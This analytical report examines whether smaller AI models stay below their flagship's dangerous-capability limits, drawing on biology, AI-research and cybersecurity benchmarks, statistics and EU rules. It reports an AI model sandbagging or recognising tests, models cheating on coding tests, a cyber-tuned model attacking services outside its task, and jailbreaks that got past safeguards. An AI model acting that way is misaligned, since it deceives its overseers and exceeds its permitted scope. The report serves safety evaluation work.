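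OpenAI combines such tests into an index. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol ranks first, followed by Terra, Luna, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, with Sol 16.2 points above GPT-5.5. The two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, therefore scored below Sol but above the previous flagship, GPT-5.5. When OpenAI discusses debugging, small-scale training and improving open models, it says Sol and Terra beat GPT-5.5 but doesn't mention Luna, so Luna's lead over GPT-5.5 may be small.

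A flagship's best measured score may be too low to serve as an upper limit for smaller models. When asked to improve open models, current and earlier models sometimes did worse at higher reasoning effort because they tuned their work too narrowly to the test. A tester who runs Sol only at the highest setting may therefore miss its best performance.

According to The Decoder's headline, Sol carried out some of Luna's post-training (the stage after a model has learned to predict ordinary text) with a fairly underspecified prompt. That is a closer link than OpenAI's system card describes. But Sol could have run the training without supplying any of the answers Luna learned from, so the headline does not establish that Luna is Sol's student.

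### Wins over the top model

In its discussion of Sonnet 5, Anthropic names no biology or AI-research test on which the model beat Mythos 5. Sonnet 5's wins were over Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which belong to the class between Sonnet and Mythos. Similarly, Haiku 4.5's most striking win, on the first virology task, was over Sonnet 4, from the class between Haiku and Opus. Opus 4.1 stayed ahead of Haiku 4.5 overall.

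There are exceptions. Haiku 4.5 led Opus 4.1 by 0.03 in protocol design and came first on one DNA-screening criterion, and Terra and Luna each beat Sol on the tacit-knowledge test. Each of these results covers only part of a test or comes from a test whose scoring rule could explain it. With dozens of scores and sub-scores to compare, a few should favour the smaller model by luck. None shows that a small model is better than the top model at biology as a whole. The o3-mini case is the most serious exception, and it involved a newer generation.

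Middle-ranking models are easier for a small model to beat because they start closer to it and are often older. The evidence that Sonnet 5 is less capable than Mythos 5 in these domains is much stronger than the evidence that it is less capable than Opus 4.8. A developer can therefore most safely conclude that a small model is below the threshold by comparing it with the developer's best model, provided that model is itself below the threshold. However, the best model is also the most likely to have crossed it.

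### Knowledge, reasoning and size

If large models mainly have an advantage in rare and tacit knowledge, small models should trail most in practical virology and least in familiar programming. Haiku 4.5's results fit this well. It scored below Sonnet 4 on questions about virology, protocols, DNA sequences and cloning, and matched it in software engineering. It scored 0.09 higher than Sonnet 4 at reading scientific figures, which depends less on stored facts.

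The two generations of OpenAI models also fit this pattern. Terra and Luna overtook GPT-5.5 on the self-improvement index within eleven weeks, but neither they nor Sol overtook it on the two tests of tacit laboratory knowledge. Progress in training seems to have helped the smaller models surpass an old flagship in AI research sooner than in hands-on biology.

Sonnet 5 fits the distinction between knowledge and programming less well. It trailed Mythos 5 by similar margins on both, 11 points on the virology questions and 9 points on Novel Compiler. It was also far behind in speeding up language-model training, even though a model can time each attempt and try again. That result fits the narrower hypothesis that small models catch up only on familiar kinds of problems, since in open-ended research a model has to decide what to try.

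The shell assembly result is the hardest to reconcile with an advantage for larger models. In one condition, the models had no training data or specialised protein model and had to rely on their own knowledge of biology, yet Sonnet 5 still did better than both Opus models. The task may require a few general principles about proteins, which take up little of a model's capacity, rather than many rare facts. If so, "knowledge-heavy" is too broad a label for predicting which biology tests a small model will fail, and designing biological molecules may be one of the areas where small models come closest to large ones.

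GPT-6.1 Terra, which matches GPT-6 Astra on long professional computer tasks, could be a harder test of these ideas. Judging by the GPT-5.6 family, Terra is most likely to match Astra in AI research and most likely to trail it in tacit laboratory knowledge.

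## Cybersecurity tests of smaller models

If a smaller model can overtake its flagship in any dangerous domain, cybersecurity is a likely one, because a program can often check whether an attack has worked. ExploitGym, a benchmark that OpenAI ran on all three GPT-5.6 models, gives a model a known software flaw to turn into a working exploit. The model succeeds only if it retrieves a secret code it has no permission to read and an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw. Developers can use checks like this as rewards in training, and attackers can use them to find a successful attempt even if only one in a hundred works.

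Attempts also take little time. OpenAI limits each ExploitGym attempt to two or six hours, so pass@k matters more here than in laboratory biology, at least for an attacker with a private copy of the software. Repeating an attack on a live system is riskier, which is one reason OpenAI scores CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, by how often a single attempt succeeds.

Hacking skill also grows out of general programming ability. Anthropic did not deliberately train Claude Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and thinks any skill it has there probably comes from general improvements. Even so, in the published tests, small models seldom beat flagships at hacking or come as close to them as they do in everyday coding, where they score within a few points.

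### The GPT-5.6 family

OpenAI checks for the High level partly with 63 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles whose solution reveals a hidden string. It chose puzzles that an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, seldom solved even with a lot of computing power. Sol, the flagship, solved 96.7%. Of the cheaper models, Terra scored between Sol and GPT-5.5, the previous flagship, and Luna scored between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Terra had also overtaken an older flagship in coding.

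The order was the same on ExploitGym, which is harder and much larger. Its 869 challenges cover 502 flaws in ordinary programs, 181 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and 186 in the core of the Linux operating system. A model gets no credit for partial progress. In OpenAI's plot of success rate against tokens written, Sol had the best results for a given number of tokens, Terra performed much like GPT-5.5, and Luna much like GPT-5.4. In its preview of the family, OpenAI reported that all three improved strongly with more reasoning.

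Because reasoning helps so much, Terra at high effort may well outscore Sol at low effort. OpenAI's ranking doesn't rule this out, because it compares the models at equal numbers of tokens, and Terra would be using far more tokens than Sol. This result would not violate the teacher bound, but it would undermine any clearance based on testing Sol at low effort. OpenAI avoided this mistake by giving Sol a very large computing budget when it ruled out the Critical level.

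When each model is compared at its best, no smaller model still outscores a larger one on the capture-the-flag challenges or ExploitGym. CVE-Bench is less useful for ranking siblings because OpenAI ran only 34 of its challenges, so each one is worth about 3 percentage points. All three models did slightly better on it than earlier generations.

Sol's lead depends on the test. Outside organisations tested Sol but not its siblings, so GPT-5.5 is used here as a rough substitute for Terra, which performed similarly on ExploitGym. Sol completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. Irregular, a security company, found a much smaller difference. Sol averaged 28% on Irregular's long attack scenarios, about 3 points more than GPT-5.5, and the two models were within 2 points on three kinds of shorter challenge.

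Terra's lower price would not make up for the larger of these gaps. Terra costs half as much per token as Sol, so a user could run it twice for the price of one Sol attempt. If Terra completed the network attack 20% of the time, as GPT-5.5 did, two attempts would have a 36% chance of at least one success, compared with 70% for one Sol attempt. Terra would need six attempts to beat one Sol attempt, at three times its price. If the gap were only 3 points, as on Irregular's scenarios, two Terra attempts would easily beat one Sol attempt. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and use the same number of tokens.

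### Why one rating comes with different safeguards

The High rating covers all skill levels from the High threshold up to Critical, so Sol and Luna can both receive it even though Sol solved nearly all the capture-the-flag challenges and Luna solved fewer than GPT-5.5. Both models need strong safeguards, but not necessarily the same ones.

Many of the safeguards are the same for all three models. OpenAI trained each one to refuse prohibited requests, and on test prompts drawn from real use, Sol followed its cybersecurity policy 98.1% of the time, Terra 98.7% and Luna 98.6%. A fast classifier also scans conversations for sensitive topics and passes suspicious conversations to a reasoning model, which can block the answer. The whole system caught 80.6% of a deliberately difficult set of dangerous cybersecurity conversations.

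Sol and Terra have an additional layer, in which classifiers monitor their internal activations while they write. If the activations suggest harmful content, the system pauses the answer until a second check is complete. Luna lacks this layer but has an updated version of the topic classifiers that OpenAI used for GPT-5.5 and earlier models, which is reasonable for a model that hacks about as well as GPT-5.4.

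Luna's price is the weak point in this arrangement. OpenAI designed its safeguards partly to stop small groups with moderate skills and little money from attacking large numbers of poorly defended systems. Such groups may care more about how many attacks they can run than about the model's peak skill, so a ranking by capability could understate Luna's usefulness to them.

OpenAI also relies on the ranking when it lets ChatGPT and Codex users retry a prompt on a less capable model, an option it offers because Sol's protections sometimes interfere with legitimate work. This is safe if the second model is weaker at the requested task or if its own safeguards block dangerous requests. But a model with a lower average score may not be weaker at that task, and safeguards can fail. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which get around the protections for many different requests,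 in every round of its cybersecurity testing, often within hours. Its testers had information about the safeguards that real attackers would lack, and OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

### Claude Sonnet 5

Anthropic published more scores for its small model. It ran Sonnet 5 on four tests with the safeguards switched off:

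- **ExploitBench** uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and gives credit for up to 16 capabilities on the way to a complete exploit.
- **OSS-Fuzz** asks a model to find a flaw in open-source software without any clues and start to exploit it. Grades run from 0.2 for making the program crash to 1.0 for taking control of it.
- **CyberGym** asks a model to reproduce known flaws from a description, with one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks.
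- **Firefox 147** gives a model known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine, without the browser's other defences, and asks for a working exploit. Each model gets 250 trials.

The table compares Sonnet 5 with its predecessor and two larger models. The CyberGym score for Mythos 5 comes from Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, and the rest come from Anthropic.

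| Measure | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average capabilities shown (of 16) | 3.07 | 4.18 | 5.56 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 0 | 0 | 2 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with no score (lower is better) | 68.4% | 45.5% | 38.5% | 20.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz, highest grade | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 65.2% | 52.7% | 78.1% | 83.8% |
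| Firefox 147, complete exploits | 0% | 0% | 8.8% | 88.4% |

Sonnet 5 is behind Opus 4.8 on all but one measure and far behind Mythos 5 on all of them. Anthropic also considers Opus 4.7 better at hacking than Sonnet 5. These gaps are much wider than in ordinary programming, where Sonnet 5 was less than 3 points behind Opus 4.8 on CursorBench and at most about 10 points behind Mythos 5 on ProgramBench. Hacking skill may come from general coding ability, but two models that code almost equally well can still differ greatly in hacking skill.

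The exception is the highest grade each model reached on OSS-Fuzz. Sonnet 5 reached 0.8 on two targets, while Opus 4.8 never got past 0.6. A model's best result can matter more than its average for a safety decision, since an attacker may need only one serious flaw. But two successes among roughly 830 targets are weak evidence that Sonnet 5 is the better model at this level. If the two models were equally likely to reach 0.8, two successes between them would both be Sonnet 5's one time in four. Even if its lead over Opus 4.8 is real, Sonnet 5 is far from Anthropic's frontier, since Mythos 5 reached the full 1.0 on 13 targets.

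On CyberGym, Sonnet 5 scored 12.5 points below Sonnet 4.6, the older model in its class. Chance can't explain a gap that large across 1,507 tasks. Yet Sonnet 5 beat Sonnet 4.6 on the other three tests. Reproducing a flaw from a description and building an exploit evidently depend on somewhat different skills, so a model can get worse at one while improving at the other. If Anthropic had used only CyberGym, it would have concluded that Sonnet 5 was less capable at hacking than Sonnet 4.6.

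### How far zero is from success

Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits on either ExploitBench or Firefox 147, but this is only weak evidence of how close it came. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 showed about twice as many capabilities per attempt as Opus 4.8 but produced 66 times as many complete exploits. An exploit needs every part to work, so moderate improvements in the parts can raise the number of complete exploits from almost none to many.

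On Firefox 147, Sonnet 5 reached the halfway grade in 13.2% of trials, up from 8.8% for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.8 reached at least that grade in 68.8% of trials and finished the exploit in 8.8%. Opus 4.8 therefore failed to finish most of the exploits it got halfway through, and Sonnet 5, which got that far much less often, would probably need more than a slight improvement to finish any. Testers can judge this only if a benchmark records partial progress. ExploitGym gives a model zero whether it fails at the first step or the last.

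Anthropic ran a second version of ExploitBench in which a prompt told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. Sonnet 5's average rose from 3.96 capabilities to 4.18, still well below Opus 4.8's 5.56 with the same prompt. This is only one simple form of elicitation, and the test didn't measure what training on security tasks could add.

### Small models from 2025

Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 15 of 32 puzzles from Cybench, another capture-the-flag set, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 22. Each model had up to 30 attempts at each puzzle. A model with a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30. Most of the puzzles Haiku 4.5 failed were therefore ones it could solve very rarely, if ever, so unreliability alone doesn't explain its lower score.

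This is better evidence for the bound than a gap on a single attempt, because the smaller model stays behind even when both models can retry many times. It doesn't show that Haiku 4.5 would stay behind at equal cost.

OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the larger o3, outscoring it in one of three categories of capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI rated both models below High in cybersecurity, so o4-mini's lead in that category had no effect on their safeguards.

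### What targeted training adds

None of these results shows how well a small model could hack if its developer trained it specifically for that. The best evidence comes from a large model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced in November 2026. OpenAI trained it to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes the model as a variant of GPT-6 Astra and rates it Critical in cybersecurity.

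OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber by training Astra further on security work, not by distilling it into a smaller model, according to a summary on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber costs twice as much per token as Astra, and OpenAI initially offered it only to security organisations it had approved. Because the two models had similar starting points, comparing them shows the effect of targeted training.

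OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical, the highest level in its framework, so the training did not change the rating. GPT-6 Cyber solved 48.5% of ExploitGym, compared with 42.4% for a version of Astra that refused fewer requests. But Astra solved more challenges than GPT-6 Cyber on FrontierCyber, Irregular's test of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real products. The extra training seems to have improved some cybersecurity skills but not all of them.

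GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model, gained more. Machine Heart reports that it scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, 13.5 points more than the ordinary GPT-5.5, and 69.8% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser engines, where GPT-5.5 scored 63.1%. Its lead on CyberGym was under 4 points. Some of these gains may reflect fewer refusals instead of greater skill. ExploitGym scores also depend on test conditions, so they can't safely be compared across announcements. The model's successor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was later reported to have a lower ExploitGym score, 32.1%, probably because the settings had changed.

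General progress has improved models' hacking ability more than specialised security training has. Astra, a general-purpose model, beat GPT-5.6 Cyber by 10 points on ExploitGym. OpenAI's security training then added 6 points to Astra's score. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A small general-purpose model could therefore be better at hacking than a large specialised model from an earlier generation.

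A developer that gives a small model targeted training should still test it directly, even if it had good reason to clear the original model on the basis of its flagship's clearance. Terra performed much like GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym. If security training helped Terra as much as it appears to have helped GPT-5.5, the trained model might outscore Sol without such training on that test, while remaining weaker at most other things. Google has already announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a cybersecurity version of one of its cheaper models.

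Specialisation can also change a model's behaviour. In one test, GPT-5.6 Cyber attacked services outside its assigned task 5.51% of the time. OpenAI reduced this to 0.07% in GPT-6 Cyber, but Astra's rate was zero. A finding that a flagship model stays within its limits may therefore not apply to a version trained to attack software, whatever its size.

### The smaller GPT-6 models

*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026) reports safety results for two of Astra's sibling models, and OpenAI's addendum to Astra's system card reports them for another, GPT-6.1 Terra. Astra's results can't show that any of these models is safe, so the GPT-5.6 family has to serve as a rough guide to their possible capabilities. In that family, each step down to a smaller model lowered performance on ExploitGym by about as much as going back one generation.

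If the same pattern held, GPT-6.1 Terra would hack about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High but not Critical. There are two reasons not to rely on this. GPT-6.1 Terra came out after the first GPT-6 models and matches Astra on long professional computer tasks, so it may be closer to its flagship than the older Terra was. The jump from Sol to Astra was also unusually large, so a model could be much better than Sol and still worse than Astra. The Critical threshold lies somewhere between Sol and Astra.

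Some existing tests would do little to show whether a small model is below the threshold. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a smaller sibling could score nearly as high and still be much less capable on harder targets. ExploitGym and FrontierCyber could better distinguish the two, since Astra failed more than half the challenges on each. But even a low FrontierCyber score should be interpreted carefully. Irregular first credited GPT-5.6 Sol with 19 of 197 challenges (10%), and its later comparison with Astra credited the same model with 34 of 226 (15%). The change in challenges may explain the difference, but a developer trying to show that a small model is below the threshold should leave a margin larger than that gap.

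## How to test whether a student stays within its teacher's limits

When testers compare two models they compare scores, and a score usually falls short of what the model can do. Let U be the shortfall. The gap that testers see is then

observed gap = (C_student − C_flagship) + (U_flagship − U_student)

where C is a model's capability in the domain, as before. If the testers elicit the student better than the flagship, the second bracket is positive, and the student can seem to lead when it doesn't. If they elicit the flagship better, the student seems safer than it is.

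Unless luck or cheating has inflated it, a flagship's measured score is only a lower limit on its capability. An apparent inversion may therefore mean that the test failed to elicit the flagship's full capability. In the earlier hypothetical case, the student scored 55 in cybersecurity and the flagship scored 50, against a threshold of 52. Suppose the developer elicits the flagship more thoroughly and it scores 58. The student is then within its teacher's limits, but the flagship was over the threshold all along and should not have been cleared. After an inversion near a threshold, the developer has to find out whether the student is stronger or the earlier test of the flagship was too weak.

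### What can distort the comparison

Counting refusals as failures makes a model that refuses more look less capable. Suppose a teacher can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses 20, including 12 it could have solved. It scores 48. A student that can solve 52 and refuses none appears to be 4 points ahead when it is 8 behind. If the student refuses more than the teacher, the same scoring understates the student's ability. Models do differ in how often they refuse. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Testing helpful-only versions of both models removes most of this problem.

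A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It would first have to recognise the test, and recent models often do. Compared with earlier Claude models, Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often that it might be in a test, though Anthropic saw only modest effects on its behaviour. Haiku 4.5 recognised the scenarios in one set of alignment tests so often that Anthropic did not trust its good results enough to report them in full.

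Neither finding shows that a model hid a dangerous skill. But testing a helpful-only version offers little protection against sandbagging, because removing refusals doesn't necessarily stop a model from giving wrong answers on purpose. A better check is to train the model briefly on similar tasks with known answers. If its score rises far more than such brief training should produce, it probably had the skill already.

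Cheating makes scores too high. Some models write code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. Anthropic tested models on coding problems it had picked because earlier models cheated on them, and caught Claude Haiku 4.5 cheating 6% of the time and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 1% of the time. A difference like this could reverse the order of two models whose scores are only a few points apart. Testers therefore need hidden test cases and should read a sample of the successful attempts.

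Reporting the best score from several versions of a model adds a smaller error. If five versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. Reporting the best score is a sensible precaution when testing one model, but a comparison is fair only if the flagship's score is also the best of the same number of versions.

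Both models also need the same tools, time limits and budgets, but identical settings can still favour one of them. A program designed around the flagship's behaviour may work poorly with a smaller model, and OpenAI found that more reasoning effort sometimes lowered a model's score. Testers should give both models the same budget but choose the best settings for each, using practice tasks that don't count towards the score.

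Testers can miss rare successes if they make only a few attempts. Even 30 failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of almost 10% per attempt.

Saturated tests make real differences between models look smaller. Suppose a test has 50 tasks, and both models solve the 45 easy ones. Of the five hard tasks, the flagship solves four and the student solves one. Their scores of 98% and 92% look close, although the flagship solves four times as many of the hard tasks, which are the ones that matter.

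### What 15 out of 32 can show

Chance adds errors of its own, and on small tests they are large. Haiku 4.5 solved 15 of 32 Cybench puzzles and Sonnet 4 solved 22, a gap of 22 percentage points. If these were independent samples, the standard error of the gap would be

√( 0.469 × 0.531 / 32 + 0.688 × 0.313 / 32 ) ≈ 0.12

or 12 points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z of about 1.8, just short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require before they call a difference significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 45-point lead for Sonnet 4 to a 2-point lead for Haiku 4.5.

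But the samples aren't independent if both models worked on the same 32 puzzles, as they presumably did. Some puzzles are easy for both models and some are too hard for both, and neither kind helps to rank them. A paired comparison uses only the puzzles on which the models differ. If Sonnet 4 alone solved b of the n puzzles and Haiku 4.5 alone solved c, the gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

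√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Anthropic published the totals, which fix b − c at 7 but don't determine b or c individually. The table shows the two extreme cases and one in between. Its last column gives the 95% upper confidence limit on Haiku 4.5's score minus Sonnet 4's. With so few puzzles, all these figures are approximate.

| Solved only by Haiku 4.5 | Solved only by Sonnet 4 | Standard error | z | Upper limit on Haiku 4.5's lead |
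|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 points | 3.0 | −10 points |
| 3 | 10 | 11 points | 2.1 | −4 points |
| 10 | 17 | 16 points | 1.4 | +4 points |

There is strong evidence that Haiku 4.5 is weaker than Sonnet 4 if it solved nothing that Sonnet 4 couldn't. But if it solved ten puzzles that Sonnet 4 failed in 30 attempts each, it has skills that Sonnet 4 lacks, regardless of how many each model solved in total. Models tend to solve many of the same tasks, so pairing their results by task usually gives a smaller standard error than treating the samples as independent. It also lets testers see which tasks only the smaller model solved.

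Treating 30 attempts at each of 32 puzzles as 960 independent results would give a standard error of about 2 points instead of 12. The extra attempts are still useful if testers compare success rates puzzle by puzzle, whereas Anthropic's totals count a puzzle that a model solved once in 30 attempts the same as one it solved every time.

### Setting a margin in advance

A developer who relies on the teacher's capabilities as a limit on the student's needs evidence that the student isn't better by enough to matter. The lack of a statistically significant difference isn't enough, because a small enough test will almost never show one. For example, Anthropic reports no statistically significant difference between the released version of Haiku 4.5 and the higher-scoring version whose results it published. On a test of 32 tasks, two versions could score 20 percentage points apart without the difference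 being statistically significant.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug isn't much worse than the standard one. Their solution is a non-inferiority test. They choose the largest difference they would accept before the trial starts, and the drug passes only if the confidence interval rules out anything larger. An AI developer can use the same test to show that the flagship isn't inferior to the student by more than a margin m. In each domain it requires

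d + 1.645 × SE < m

where d is the student's score minus the flagship's and SE is the standard error from the paired comparison. The left side is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. If the student is really better by m or more, it has at most about a 5% chance of passing. A small or noisy test now counts against the developer, because it makes the interval wider.

Haiku 4.5 would pass on Cybench with a margin of 5 points for every possible split of the puzzles, even though its z of 1.8 isn't significant by the usual standard. It would fail with a margin of zero if it had solved ten puzzles alone.

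The margin should depend on how far the flagship scores below the threshold. For the hypothetical flagship, the margin in cybersecurity can be 2 points at most, and less once the developer allows for error in the flagship's score. The developer has to set the margin before seeing the results, or it could pick one that the student meets.

When a threshold corresponds to a clear test score, it is simpler to check that the student's own upper limit is below that score than to compare the models. The comparison is most useful when the flagship was cleared on evidence that nobody has collected for the student, such as an uplift trial. The developer must then argue that a lead of m points on an automated test couldn't put the student over the threshold, and no statistical test can replace that judgement.

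How many tasks the test needs depends mostly on how far the student is behind its teacher. Suppose the two models get different results on 20% of tasks and the margin is 5 points. If the student is 10 points behind, about 50 tasks give it an 80% chance of passing. If it is as good as the teacher, it needs about 500 for the same chance. Large tests are therefore needed mainly for students close to the teacher's level, which deserve closer scrutiny anyway.

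### Testing many domains

A developer has to check several domains, often with several tests in each. Suppose it runs 20 independent tests on a student and a flagship that are equally good at everything. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing the student to be significantly better, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A single significant result is therefore weak evidence that the student is better, and the developer should repeat that test with new tasks before drawing a conclusion.

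Statisticians often handle this problem by requiring stronger evidence from every test. In a search for inversions, that would make real ones easier to miss, which is a worse mistake than a false alarm. The non-inferiority test doesn't need this correction if the student has to pass in every domain. A student that is too strong in one domain has at most about a 5% chance of passing there, so its chance of passing in every domain is no higher.

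Requiring a pass in every domain makes safe students fail more often. If a safe student has an 80% chance of passing in each of ten domains, and the results are independent, it has only an 11% chance of passing in all ten. With a little more than twice as many tasks, its chance rises to 98% in each domain and 82% in all ten. A failure in one domain is a reason to do more testing in that domain only.

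### The EU's conditions for a "similarly safe" model

The European Union has its own rules for relying on another model's safety record. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the drafters had about 5 to 15 companies in mind, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

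An earlier version, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), mentioned distillation by name. It let a developer reuse the risk analysis of a "safe originator model" for models it had derived directly from that model, including distilled ones. To qualify, the derived model had to score no higher than the original, beyond a negligible margin of error, on every benchmark of general capabilities. The developer also had to have foreseen no new ways for the derived model to cause harm and made no changes likely to increase its general or dangerous capabilities.

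In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the draft, Hugging Face welcomed the effort to avoid duplicated work. The drafters worried that too broad a definition could open "a big loop-hole". The benchmark condition was also weak because a student could trail on every general benchmark and still lead in cybersecurity.

In the final Code, Samwald and colleagues dropped the requirement that one model derive from the other. A developer can treat any model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" for a particular risk if it meets these conditions:

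- The developer released the reference model before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or has put it through the full risk assessment, found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
- The developer knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, which the Code takes for granted with a company's own models, and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.
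- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause this kind of harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant "light-weight benchmarks". The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk.

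These conditions require the domain-level bound. Every developer must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. A student that outscores the reference model in cybersecurity can still qualify for the other three. Within each risk, the score condition is stricter than a comparison of averages because the student can't outscore the reference model on any relevant benchmark. It is weaker than the task-level bound because the student may still solve individual problems that the reference model can't.

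Haiku 4.5 would have had trouble meeting the score condition in biology. It beat Sonnet 4 on the first long virology task and on part of the DNA-screening test, so Sonnet 4 could serve as its reference only if Anthropic argued that these gains were immaterial. Opus 4.1 would be a poor substitute because it had stricter safeguards than Haiku 4.5, and having weaker safeguards than the reference can disqualify a model. A flagship above a capability threshold can be a safe reference because its safeguards help make its risks acceptable, but the student then needs comparable safeguards.

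For a model that qualifies, the developer does not have to bring in outside evaluators, give independent researchers free access or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates that the Code otherwise requires for a developer's most capable models. The developer must still assess the new model before release, but may reuse any earlier work that remains appropriate. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, allows lighter tests that only confirm the model is within established bounds. If the reference model no longer counts as safe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the full assessment.

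The benchmarks may be lightweight, but developers have to run them to the Code's general standard for evaluations. They must guard against sandbagging and match the tools, prompting and fine-tuning that a likely attacker could use. Testers should also have access to a helpful-only version of the model where appropriate. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists flexible token limits in cybersecurity and pass@5 scores in biology among the methods developers have reported.

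The conditions don't specify how large a "negligible" margin of error can be. A non-inferiority test would require a specific margin, and would stop a developer from treating noisy results that show no clear difference as proof that two models are equally capable.

### A procedure with triggers for full testing

A developer could put these ideas together as follows, whether or not the flagship taught the student:

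1. List the skills that each capability threshold covers, and choose automated tests for all of them. Set the margins and the number of tasks.
2. Prepare helpful-only versions of both models, and read transcripts to find any remaining refusals.
3. Run both models on the same tasks, with the same tools, up to the highest reasoning effort that users can buy. Make several attempts at each task. Then compare the models again at equal cost, because a student's low price buys more attempts.
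4. Calculate the upper limit on the student's lead in each domain and compare it with the margin. Compare the student's own upper limit with the threshold as well.
5. Clear the student only in domains where it passes both checks and nothing triggers full testing.
6. Repeat the tests after further training, or when users get new tools or larger budgets. METR's template also suggests lighter tests during development, for example each time effective training compute doubles.

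Full testing means the slower studies that suit each domain, such as long open-ended hacking runs with a large budget, or expert red-teaming and uplift trials in biology. Any of the following should trigger it:

- The upper limit on the student's lead exceeds the margin, and the student could plausibly be at the threshold. An inversion far below the threshold is worth recording but doesn't justify a human trial.
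- The student went through reinforcement learning after distillation, on tasks from that domain or a closely related one.
- The student learned from specialist data, or from a specialist teacher, that the flagship's training did not include.
- The automated tests can't rank the models, because of saturation or signs of sandbagging or cheating.

In the earlier example of a hypothetical student, the flagship is 2 points below the threshold in cybersecurity and far below it in the other domains. Suppose the developer runs 200 tasks per domain, and the models get different results on 30% of them.

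| | Flagship | Student | Student's lead | Upper limit | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70 | 60 | −10 | −3.7 | 5 | Passes |
| AI research | 60 | 50 | −10 | −3.7 | 5 | Passes |
| Cybersecurity | 50 | 55 | +5 | +11.3 | 2 | Full testing |

In cybersecurity, even a student that scored the same as the flagship would fail, with an upper limit of 6.4 points. To pass, it would have to score more than 4 points below the flagship. This requirement is strict but reasonable when the flagship is so close to the threshold.

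### The cost of testing more

With five attempts at each task, this example requires 3,000 runs per model. If each run costs $10, testing the student costs $30,000. Testing the flagship costs another $30,000, unless the developer kept results from comparable settings. Long tasks could cost many times more. For example, Anthropic gave each model a budget of $10,000 for a single attempt at its protein-design experiment. These sums are still small for a company that trains frontier models, and automated tests can run in parallel.

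Time is scarcer, because the Code (Samwald et al.) suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and developers sometimes leave less than that between releases. They would have to build the tests once and reuse them, replacing any tasks that leak or become too easy.

If developers applied the reinforcement-learning trigger to every domain, it could remove most of the savings from testing smaller models less, because nearly all reasoning models go through reinforcement learning. If they applied it only to domains related to that training, it would mostly require full testing in cybersecurity and AI research, since developers reward models heavily for writing code that works. Full testing in those domains takes mostly machine time. Biology, where full testing takes the most expert time, would meet the trigger's conditions less often, so developers would keep much of the savings.

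It also fits the principle behind lighter testing. According to the third draft of the Code, a developer doesn't need a more elaborate test when a simple but rigorous one conclusively rules out a level of risk. If the flagship is far below the threshold, a student that is 10 points behind on 200 well-chosen tasks, at full effort and without refusals, could meet that standard, but a lower average on general benchmarks could not.

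Automated tests may still miss a small model that is unusually good at helping people. To check, a developer could occasionally run a full human study on a randomly chosen small model that has passed the tests. If people got less help from the small model than from the flagship in every study, the developer would have direct evidence that it can rely on automated rankings. If they got more help from the small model in any study, the developer would need wider safety margins or more human studies.
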